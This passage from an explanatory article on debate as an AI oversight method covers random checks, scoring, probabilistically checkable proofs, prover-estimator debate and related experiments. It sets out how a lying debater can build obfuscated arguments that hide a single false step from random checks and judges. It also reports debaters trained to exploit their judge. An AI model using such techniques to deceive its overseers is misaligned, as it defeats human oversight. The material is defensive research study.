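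Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version when they published it, and commenters soon found ways to exploit it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with a 20% chance of winning the debate could raise that chance to 50% with a baseless challenge. The challenge also lets a partner read the whole debate, which could help a team coordinate its own answers. If each team could challenge only once, a dishonest team might do so early to use up the opportunity.

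One commenter proposed restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions and giving the challenger the win if the two answers differed. That removes the guess, but a team could then agree to answer "yes" to everything. The organisers could reverse the question for one partner at random, asking one whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it isn't. The challenger could also word the question so that "yes" would damage the other team's case. Neither remedy solves the problem of obscure questions, on which two honest partners might disagree.

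In their 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version without the guessing, in which the absent partner reads the debate only up to the original statement and then answers all the questions about it. This is closer to questioning a saved copy, although two people will never be able to predict each other's answers as well as two copies of a model can.

### Cross-examination in newer protocols

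*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommends looking to competitive debating formats, such as American policy debate, for new rules. Competitive debating includes questioning, but a human speaker being questioned remembers everything said so far. Although borrowing the format would make evasion more visible, a liar could still adapt its answers unless the questions went to a copy with no knowledge of the later debate.

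Some recent theory has moved away from this kind of exchange. In prover-estimator debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, without offering counterarguments. The protocol is meant to handle false arguments whose errors are hard to find, which cross-examination alone can't do. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments, and then cross-examination, without losing that protection. It also asks whether techniques from proofs with several provers would help.

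## Checking branches at random

Written records and saved copies can hold a liar to its answers, but Bob still has to know which answer to attack. If he doesn't, the judge can use a random branch check, which chooses the part of the argument to examine by chance, so neither debater can steer the choice away from the lie.

### How many checks it takes

Suppose a fraction f of the leaves is false. A leaf drawn at random is true with probability 1 − f, so k independent draws all turn up true leaves with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false leaf is therefore

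1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Share of leaves that are false | Checks for even odds | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 710 | 2,357 |
| 1 in 2^20 | About 727,000 | About 2.4 million |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the argument. If 10% of the leaves are false, 22 checks find an error about 90% of the time, whether there are a thousand leaves or a billion. But if only one leaf in 1,024 is false, it takes about 710 checks to have an even chance of finding it. Never checking the same leaf twice lowers that to 512, and being certain still takes all 1,024. An opponent who knew where the error was could point to it, and by the bound in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge would then read 13 bits of a written record of 1,024 logical steps.

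A debater who guesses which branch to follow is no more likely to find an error than one who picks a leaf at random. Barnes and colleagues note that each guess between two halves discards, on average, half of the remaining errors. With 32 errors among 2^20 leaves, an average of one error remains after five guesses, with fifteen guesses still to make, so the chance of ending on a false leaf is 1 in 32,768.

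Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, judges can trust an argument only when random checking would find any flaws in it. The argument must therefore be either small or robust, where "robust" means that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a robust argument in their work on prover-estimator debate. The claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Say there are 900 studies and Alice reports that 600 are favourable. If the claim is false, at most 450 are favourable, so she has misreported at least 150 of the 600, or a quarter. Checking eight of the 600 at random will then find a misreported one about 90% of the time.

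Chen and colleagues think that adding redundancy can make many tasks robust, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They also argue that because human judgement is error-prone, a conclusion that one wrong answer could overturn doesn't mean much. Barnes and Christiano are less hopeful, and believe that many important decisions can't be justified by any argument that is small or robust enough.

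### What a lie has to cost

A check that usually misses can still deter lying if being caught is expensive enough. Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, a lie gains a debater G if the checks miss it and costs L if they find it. If the checks find it with probability p, lying is unprofitable only if

pL > (1 − p)G.

At 90% detection, L only has to be more than a ninth of G. If the judge makes one check and one leaf in 1,024 is false, L has to be more than 1,023 times G.

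The game that Irving and colleagues proposed can't impose a penalty like that. A debater can only win or lose, so one who is caught loses at most the chance of winning they already had. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose that an undetected lie makes a win certain. For an evenly matched debater, G is then 1/2 and L is at most 1/2, so the checks have to catch more than half of all lies. Raising the stakes to 1,000 points doesn't help, because it multiplies G and L by the same factor.

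Scoring can separate an honest debater from a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by how much evidence the outcome gives for one forecast over the other, and train the debaters to maximise their expected score. In the usual version, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two forecasts. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If it is false, the dishonest debater loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. Because the claim has a 2% chance of being false, the dishonest debater loses on average if the loss is more than 49 times the gain, and here it is about 264 times the gain.

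Large penalties also apply to honest mistakes, since an honest debater who gets one leaf in 1,024 wrong runs the same risk as the liar.

### Answer first, then draw

The detection formula assumes that the false leaves stay fixed while the judge draws. If the judge announces that the check will be on 15, Alice can put her extra prime at 9 and never be caught, even if the judge chose 15 at random.

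Suppose instead that the judge keeps the draw secret, but Alice has written down only her total. The judge draws a number and asks her whether it is prime. Because her answers aren't fixed in advance, she can answer truthfully and leave the lie for a number the judge hasn't asked about yet. She can do this for fifteen of the sixteen numbers. Only on the last must she either answer falsely or contradict her total.

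If Alice writes down all her counts before the first draw, each check has a 1 in 16 chance of landing on her extra prime, and checking eight different numbers gives an even chance of catching her. Eight checks cannot catch her if she answers as she goes.

The lying debater doesn't always have to write everything down in advance. In the halving debate, she states the counts for both halves, and then a coin decides which half to pursue. At least one of those counts is false before the coin lands, so each toss picks a false count with probability at least one half, and four tosses lead to a false leaf at least one time in 16. She can invent the next split after seeing the coin without lowering these odds, as long as she gives every answer a random draw might test before that draw.

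Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed random checks for a single AI system with no opponent. In their setting, some questions to people depend on the answers to earlier ones, so they sort the questions into levels. In their first attempt, the system revealed a few second-level answers and then proved that these followed from the first level. But the proof tolerated small changes to the first level, so the system could choose between several versions of its second-level answers after seeing which answers the judge asked to see. They fixed this by making the system send a short checksum of every level at the start and prove that its later answers matched.

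### Who picks the branch

Suppose an argument splits in two at each of ten levels, and one of its 1,024 leaves is false. At each split, someone picks which half to pursue. The table shows the chance of reaching the false leaf.

| Who picks | Both debaters know where the error is | Only the liar knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | Certain | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Liar | None | None | 1 in 1,024 |
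| Lot | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |

Letting the honest debater choose which branch to check is never worse than choosing one at random. But when both sides make arguments, the judge doesn't know who is honest. With a random choice, the judge doesn't need to know, and the chance of finding an error doesn't depend on what the debaters know. However, that chance is very small when errors are this rare, and a liar can keep them this rare by building an argument out of steps that neither side can evaluate.

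In their 2019 experiments, the OpenAI researchers let the dishonest debater choose the branch, but only from objections that one debater had raised and the other had refused to concede. An honest debater who knows which claims are false objects only to those and concedes any correct objection. The honest debater is then right in every remaining dispute, so the liar has no safe branch to pick. If the honest debater has to guess where to object, some of the objections will be wrong, and the liar can pick one of those.

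A debater gives up a small part of its score, called a recursion payment, each time it chooses the next topic, so a liar that keeps returning to the same question steadily loses points. If winning is worth 100 points and each choice takes away 1, a debater that reopens the same question a hundred times gives up everything it could have won. An honest debater that knows where the false leaf is, and whose opponent doesn't bid for the choice, gives up 10 points to reach it and wins 100.

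The payments also discourage guessing. With 1,024 leaves, ten guesses cost 10 points and win 100 points one time in 1,024, an expected return of about a tenth of a point. Guessing is worthwhile with 16 leaves, where it costs 4 points and returns 6.25 on average, but not with 32, where it costs 5 and returns about 3.1. An honest debater who can't locate the error will therefore stop paying. If the liar doesn't pay either, the debate ends, and the judge has to rule on an argument in which nobody has shown a flaw.

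Prover-estimator debate reverses the usual arrangement by letting the debater who wrote the subclaims pick which one to pursue, but only after the opponent has given a probability for each. That debater earns points by showing that the opponent's probabilities are wrong, so picking a safe subclaim earns little if the opponent already thought it was probably true.

### Making one error show up everywhere

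A single false leaf is hard to find because the rest of the argument looks the same whether or not that leaf is true. A probabilistically checkable proof is a proof rewritten so that any falsehood causes contradictions in many places, which gives a judge who reads a few random bits a good chance of finding one. The PCP theorem shows that proofs can be rewritten this way for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues summarise the result in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, writing that anyone can efficiently encode a solution so that reading three random bits gives a meaningful check.

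Suppose 1,025 towns lie in a ring, and Alice claims to have coloured each one red or blue so that no two neighbours match. This is impossible, because alternating colours around a ring requires an even number of towns. But Alice can alternate the colours so that only one pair of neighbours matches, where the ends meet. A judge who checks one pair of neighbours at random has a 1 in 1,025 chance of catching her.

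Now the judge asks for a longer answer. For every possible set of towns, Alice must write down whether the number of red towns in it is odd or even. Then the judge runs this test:

1. Toss a coin for each border and select the borders that come up heads.
2. Find the towns that have exactly one selected border, and look up Alice's entry for that set.
3. Check that the entry is odd if the number of selected borders is odd, and even if it is even.

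If every border were properly coloured, each would have exactly one red town, so counting red towns border by border would give the number of selected borders. A town with both its borders selected counts twice, which can't change whether the total is odd or even, so the judge can leave it out.

With three towns coloured red, blue and red, the bad border joins the third town to the first. Suppose the judge selects that border and the one between the first and second towns. The first town is on both borders, so it drops out. Of the other two towns, one is red, which is an odd number, but the judge selected two borders, which is an even number.

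A bad border has either no red towns or two, so selecting it switches the result. The judge selects Alice's bad border half the time, so it catches her half the time instead of one time in 1,025. Ten tests catch her 99.9% of the time. She can't avoid this by filling in the table some other way. If the judge had selected only the borders it left out, the test would have used the same entry. Since 1,025 is odd, one of these two selections has an odd number of borders and the other an even number, so whatever Alice writes in that entry fails for one of them.

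A judge who knew that the ring had an odd number of towns wouldn't need this test. Most proofs have more complicated rules than "these two differ" and need further tables, and the judge also has to test that each table describes a single set of claims. For a table like Alice's, the judge picks two random sets of towns and reads three entries, one for each set and one for the towns in exactly one of them. The third entry must be even if the first two are both odd or both even, and odd otherwise. If there are three towns, and so eight entries, and Alice changes only the entry for a single town, the judge catches her in 18 of the 64 ways to pick two sets.

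The table for 1,025 towns would have 2^1,025 entries, too many to write down. The PCP theorem uses shorter encodings, whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the original proof's length.

### Why human judgement breaks the method

The judge could test hundreds of borders with one entry because the rule for a border is a formula, and formulas can be added together, but many steps in an argument have no formula. In the analysis of caffeine studies, a step is correct if a person would agree that a particular study is flawed, and the only way to find out is to describe the study to someone and ask. To learn whether a random selection of 500 studies contains an odd or even number of flawed ones, someone would have to judge all 500.

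The PCP theorem, like the theorems about separated provers, is false for computations that can consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. A cleverer encoding wouldn't help, because Chen and colleagues describe a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single prover can efficiently check every computation of this kind.

As an extreme case, suppose an argument depends on 1,000 questions to a black box whose answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and the conclusion is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Alice misreports one answer, which reverses the conclusion. Her record is exactly what an honest one would be if the box had answered that question differently, so a judge who has asked the other 999 still has no idea whether the conclusion is right. An opponent who knows the answers can identify the false one, and then the judge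 has to ask only that question.

Chen and colleagues show that there is another case, besides robust computations, in which a single prover can manage without an opponent. In this case, the black box follows a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different low-degree polynomials also agree at few points, so a false answer again causes errors almost everywhere. The judge in their protocol queries the black box once. A database can be converted into this form because its contents are already written down. Human judgement has no known structure of this kind, although Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling any black box that a simple machine learning model could learn to imitate.

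## False arguments whose author cannot locate the error

A lying debater is safest when neither she nor her opponent knows which step of her argument is false, because an opponent who knew could win by pointing to it, however long the argument was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has so many steps and so few errors that neither can say which step is wrong. The liar can write down her answer for every step before the debate, so that her copies give the same answers when questioned, and she will pass almost any random check.

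### One false leaf among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Write X → Y for "if X, then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim F that both debaters know is false. She picks a statement A that neither of them can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

1. A
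2. A → F

The two claims together imply F, so the step is valid. Because F is false, exactly one of the claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Bob can prove that one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

Alice now supports each claim with two more, using new statements B and C that also have even odds of being true. She supports A with "B → A" and "(B → A) → A". She supports A → F with "C → (A → F)" and "(C → (A → F)) → (A → F)". Exactly one of these four leaves is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

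| If this is the case | The false leaf is |
|---|---|
| A and C are both true | C → (A → F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |
| A is false and B is true | B → A |
| A and B are both false | (B → A) → A |

Alice's method gives every true claim two true supports and every false claim exactly one false support, so the number of errors doesn't grow from one level to the next. A false claim expanded through ten levels has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false. After twenty levels, only one of more than a million leaves is false. Supporting A with "B" and "B → A" would be simpler, but Alice might then use a false B to support a true A, since "B → A" is true whenever A is true.

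Alice's answers are fixed, and every step of her argument is valid. Even if she writes out all 1,024 leaves and Bob reads them all, he may not know which one to attack. Cross-examining copies of Alice doesn't help, because they give the same answers. Checking one leaf at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

### Factors and counts

In another of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, has any prime factors other than itself. Bob can quickly show that it does, because showing that a number isn't prime doesn't require finding a factor. For example, if an odd number n is prime, 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, the remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime.

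Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. Much of the world's encryption depends on nobody being able to factor numbers of this size. However finely Alice divides the range, at most two of her intervals will contain a factor.

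Alice can also make the same objection to Bob's argument. His proof that the test works has many steps too, and she can say that one of them must be wrong but that she doesn't know which. In both arguments, the judge ends up checking a step that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Every step of Bob's proof is right, and so is nearly every step of Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring itself would defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that an error in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Alice's failure to find an error would then count against her. They worry more about arguments where the honest debater can't make that case. An error in the honest argument might really be hard to find, as it was in some incorrect proofs that mathematicians believed for years. Or the debater might know that an error would be easy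 to find, but only from long experience that the judge can't check.

A debater can also hide an error in a count. In the earlier example of the liar with rough estimates, Alice claims 1,010 primes where there are 1,000. Suppose both debaters know the true total but can count exactly only in short ranges. Alice spreads her ten extra primes as evenly as she can and never undercounts.

| Splits | Ranges | Primes claimed per range, on average | Ranges with a wrong count |
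|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,010 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 253 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | At most 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | At most 10 |

At first, every count is about 1% too high. But a count of one prime can't be 1% too high, so among the shortest ranges a few counts are wrong and the rest are exactly right. When a range is short enough for Bob to count, Alice's figure for it is almost certainly correct.

### A liar with nothing to invent

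This liar has no false story to keep consistent, so the popular argument that liars lose track of their stories doesn't apply to her. She needs a long list of claims that are each very likely to be true in the real world, not a false world in which RSA-2048 is prime. She lies only about the conclusion, so if Bob asks whether she believes a particular leaf in the logical example, she can honestly say that she is 99.9% sure.

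Combining these probabilities doesn't help the judge much either. If the judge treated the 1,024 leaves as independent, they would calculate about a 37% chance that all of them are true. The real chance is zero, because Alice built the argument so that exactly one leaf is false.

The judge could reject any long argument that depends on every step being correct. That would stop Alice, but it would also stop honest debaters whose true arguments have the same form. A protocol is sound if a dishonest debater can't win with a false claim, and complete if an honest debater can win with a true one. Rejecting every suspicious argument makes a protocol sound but incomplete.

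### What happened in the physics debates

The OpenAI researchers ran into this problem with human debaters. Barnes and colleagues had already noticed that a dishonest debater could make up a very large argument with a small flaw. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. In the 2020 update, Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they can tell, a debater can build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early splits, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by examining every claim.

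The recipe for arguments in ordinary language is looser than the one for logical arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats the process many times. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer easily.

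Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these false ones. In one comparison, each honest tree already had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater. Thirty independent claims that are each 99% likely to be true have a 74% chance of all being true.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may sense that one approach to a problem will be messier than another, with no basis except having solved many problems.

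These debates show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often they would work. The debaters were a small group of colleagues and contractors, and Barnes and Christiano present examples instead of a success rate. The same commenter noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. Barnes said the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so a better physicist might have found them. She also suggested in 2025 that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she had earlier pointed out that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, and that AI models might be better at it.

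### Planting a question with a known answer

If Alice doesn't know where the factors are, Bob may be able to expose her ignorance without knowing where they are himself. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, proposes that he choose two large primes, multiply them and ask a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a particular interval. The copy can't tell that this isn't the number in dispute. If it answers wrongly, Bob can continue the debate on this new question, whose answer he knows because he chose the primes. If it answers correctly, he has to attack a step in Alice's original argument.

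In ordinary cross-examination, Bob asks a copy of Alice what it means or what it would claim. He can use a planted question to test whether the copy has the knowledge that its claims depend on. To do this, he must be able to produce a question along with its hidden answer, and Alice must be unable to tell the planted question from those that come up in real debates.

Brown-Cohen and Irving use a hash function to give a counterexample to the first requirement. The task is to find a text that, combined with a given text, produces a fixed hash, such as a string that begins with many zeros. Bob can't plant an answer, because finding even one suitable pair of texts is as hard as the task itself. But if the required hash is part of the question, Bob can easily plant an answer by picking it first, computing its hash and asking for a text that produces that hash.

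They also considered limiting debates to families of problems where planting is always easy, by requiring each family to include the opposite of every problem in it. But the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. For example, a computer can quickly check whether a network has a route between two points of at most a certain length. No fast method is known for checking whether there is a longer route that never visits a point twice. The restriction would therefore require answers that honest debaters couldn't give.

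A commenter objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if the judge knew the planted question was about as hard as the real one, and that the researchers didn't know how to define that similarity usefully.

Another commenter doubted that obfuscated arguments are possible for most subjects, because the liar has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with factors but may often be hard elsewhere. The commenter's example was translation by a model that has learned a language only from texts in that language. Nobody can write out a full argument for such a translation, but a false one might soon contradict itself. A liar who mistranslates a common word has to make the false meaning fit every other sentence that contains it, and so would need something close to a coherent false world. The commenter offered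 this as an intuition, and nobody in the discussion tested it.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Prover-estimator debate takes away Bob's task of finding the error. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening payment if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
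2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He can say, for example, that exactly one of eight is false without saying which.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule combines the marks into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains points if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
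5. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they return to step 2.
6. When they reach a claim that a person can judge, the person's verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice falsely says that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into eight intervals and claims that each contains no factor, but one does. Bob first gives a 0% chance that the number is prime, so Alice gets no opening payment. He then says that exactly one of her eight claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probabilities are consistent, because in every draw from them one claim is false and the verdict is "not prime".

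Alice has to pick an interval for which Bob has given her claim a 7/8 chance. If a person can judge that claim directly and she says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 1/8 of a point if the claim is true and loses 7/8 if it is false. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, her average gain is

(7/8 × 1/8) − (1/8 × 7/8) = 0.

If Alice divides the interval into eight again, Bob's doubt about each smaller interval falls to 1/64, and her average gain is still zero. She cannot score because she does not know where the error is, although the same ignorance protected her in ordinary debate.

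Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who leaves her almost nothing to gain on average from false answers. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers at every step, so developers can't run it and would have to hope that training finds him.

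Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if she knows where the flaw is and he doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar, and that the setup could also let Bob read Alice's reasoning. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

### What stability demands

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against the truth. Suppose Alice makes a true argument with 99 steps, all of which have to hold. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, equally likely to be any of them. His probabilities are consistent, and he is off by only about 1% on any single step. Alice therefore can't penalize him much on any step, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

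The stability condition excludes arguments that Bob can attack in this way. A split is ρ-stable if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. A smaller ρ means that small doubts can do less damage. The table shows three arguments from 99 papers.

| What the conclusion requires | Papers that support it | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
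|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper supports it | 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Most papers support it | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Most papers support it | 66 | 17 | About 3.9 |

In the last case, Bob has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 favourable papers are wrong. Even if he spreads his doubt evenly, he has to give each paper about a 26% chance of being wrong, and Alice can gain points from an error that large. The points at stake also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so what she gains when Bob's claims are finally checked against the truth outweighs her earlier losses.

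To win with a true claim, Alice needs stable splits and must know the answers to her own subclaims. Bob can defeat false claims even if neither condition holds. If the only argument Alice can find for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects it. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-wrote the 2026 version with three others.

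Li and colleagues then designed a simpler protocol for the same problems. Alice splits the claim and answers every subclaim. Bob calculates ρ for her split and wins immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds from the same calculation. If Alice falsely says that 66 of 99 papers support her, he draws one of the 66 and has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a false claim. Over three levels of such splits, he reaches a false leaf at least one time in 59. About 270 debates would catch a false claim 99% of the time, although the whole tree has 970,299 leaves. In effect, the protocol checks random branches and forces Alice to make arguments on which random checks work.

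Honest debaters may be able to make their arguments more stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, report a proof that a stable version exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge directly. The proof uses majority voting, John von Neumann's method for correcting errors. The judge then needs some reason to believe that the evidence is independent, which it wouldn't be if, for example, it came from ten studies that share a faulty dataset. For mathematical proofs, where every step has to hold, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer language such as Lean to check them and keeping debate for less exact claims.

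### Does this solve the original problem?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post, and she found the paper's title somewhat misleading. For her, the difficulty had always been completeness. Anyone can stop obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one, but she wanted a way to accept the honest arguments that look like them. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step.

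Jacob Pfau, one of Irving's co-authors, asked Barnes whether she had already known that the problem concerned only completeness, since he expected this to be news to most people who had followed the subject. Irving agreed with her assessment. Unlike the 2019 rules, the protocol gives a dishonest debater a reason not to obfuscate. But it doesn't help a true argument that one wrong step would invalidate, and the honest physics arguments were largely of that kind. Li and colleagues later proved a lower bound that supports Barnes on this point, because the number of queries it requires grows with ρ.

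Barnes sees two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build for most claims or because the truth usually has a short, stable argument. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect when the debaters understand a subject well enough that they would find any flaw. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, but they have no similar sense of what a large number's factors are.

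### Experiments with trained debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long passages of text. Both debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger AI models judged the final claims. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and the prover to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

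Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had been given the passage.

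Guan and Hou's experiment can't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not merely a result of using small models, and they themselves list model size among the likely causes. The small models they used are far behind current ones and couldn't split a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test obfuscation.

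Other training experiments in 2026 used stronger models but simpler games. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's mathematics experiment, the critic had to name an error, which works when it can find one. *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that debate training made proposed answers more accurate but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many responses and keeping the one that scores best. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Where optimising against the judge led debaters to exploit its weaknesses, more rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Optimising both debaters gave no clear advantage over optimising one against an unchanging critic. A computer can check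 the answers to all these tasks, so researchers can measure accuracy, but the results don't show what happens when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument.

Irving thinks that most debate experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and wants datasets built to expose them. Pfau has proposed one for measuring how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau says it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

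## How language models behave when they argue for false answers

Cross-examination is worthwhile only if a lying model would otherwise change its answers to suit the debate. Guessing games are a simple way to test whether models do this, because a model keeping a secret should give the same answers about it regardless of what else it is asked.

### Keeping a secret word

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the basic test. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays twenty questions, gives up and asks what the object was. The user then regenerates that last reply. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that also fits every earlier answer, whereas a person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) adapts the test for classroom use. The chatbot behaves like a player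 who cheats by switching from "heron" to "duck", although it may never have chosen a word.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, measured how often this happens. A program played four turns of hangman with a model that was supposed to have chosen a word, then split the conversation into branches. In one branch, it asked for the word. In each of five others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the clues, and one was the word the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Each figure comes from 50 games.

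| Model | Hangman, public transcript only | Hangman, with private notes | Patient, public transcript only | Patient, with private notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

All four models can reason privately before they reply, but Baldelli and colleagues deleted that reasoning after every turn, as standard chat interfaces do. A word the model chose in private was therefore gone by the next turn. When the researchers let the model keep a short private note and rewrite it each turn, most of the failures at hangman disappeared.

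They also prove that a model without notes can't both keep more than one word possible and answer correctly for whichever word it picked. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the transcript so far, and the player guesses the letter A. The model sees the same transcript whichever word it chose, so its chance of answering yes is the same, but the right answer is yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz".

The argument assumes that the model's choice of word varies from game to game. A model that always picked "jazz" could work out its word again on every turn without notes. Alice's rule for producing false prime counts works the same way. Failing at hangman therefore doesn't show that a model would change its story in a debate, where it can often derive the next false answer from the question. Private notes help a liar whose story doesn't follow from such a rule. If the liar writes its story down before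 developers save a copy of the liar, and the copy keeps the notes, the copy can tell the same story.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked each of 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was, say, 4. They did this in 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks a number before hearing the question and answers truthfully, its rates of saying yes to the ten numbers must add up to about 100%. For 11 of the models, the total was below 5%, because they said no to almost everything.

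A total near 100% doesn't prove that the model had picked a number. One version of GPT-4o scored 108.5% with ten numbers, but 218% with three and 8% with twenty.

The models did better at avoiding contradictions within one conversation. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, GPT-4o had to secretly choose an object and answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and got through all 250 questions in 13.5% of games. This share rose only to 27.5% when the researchers told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings. Many of the contradictions must therefore have been mistakes in comparing things, which sticking to one object doesn't prevent.

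GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current ones would probably last longer without contradicting themselves. But most debates contain fewer than 75 questions, so even a model with no fixed secret can finish one without a contradiction.

### Mistaken models and lying models

A model that gives a wrong answer may believe it. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, count a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gives the right one when asked normally. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a stricter test, in which the model must believe the opposite at the moment it answers.

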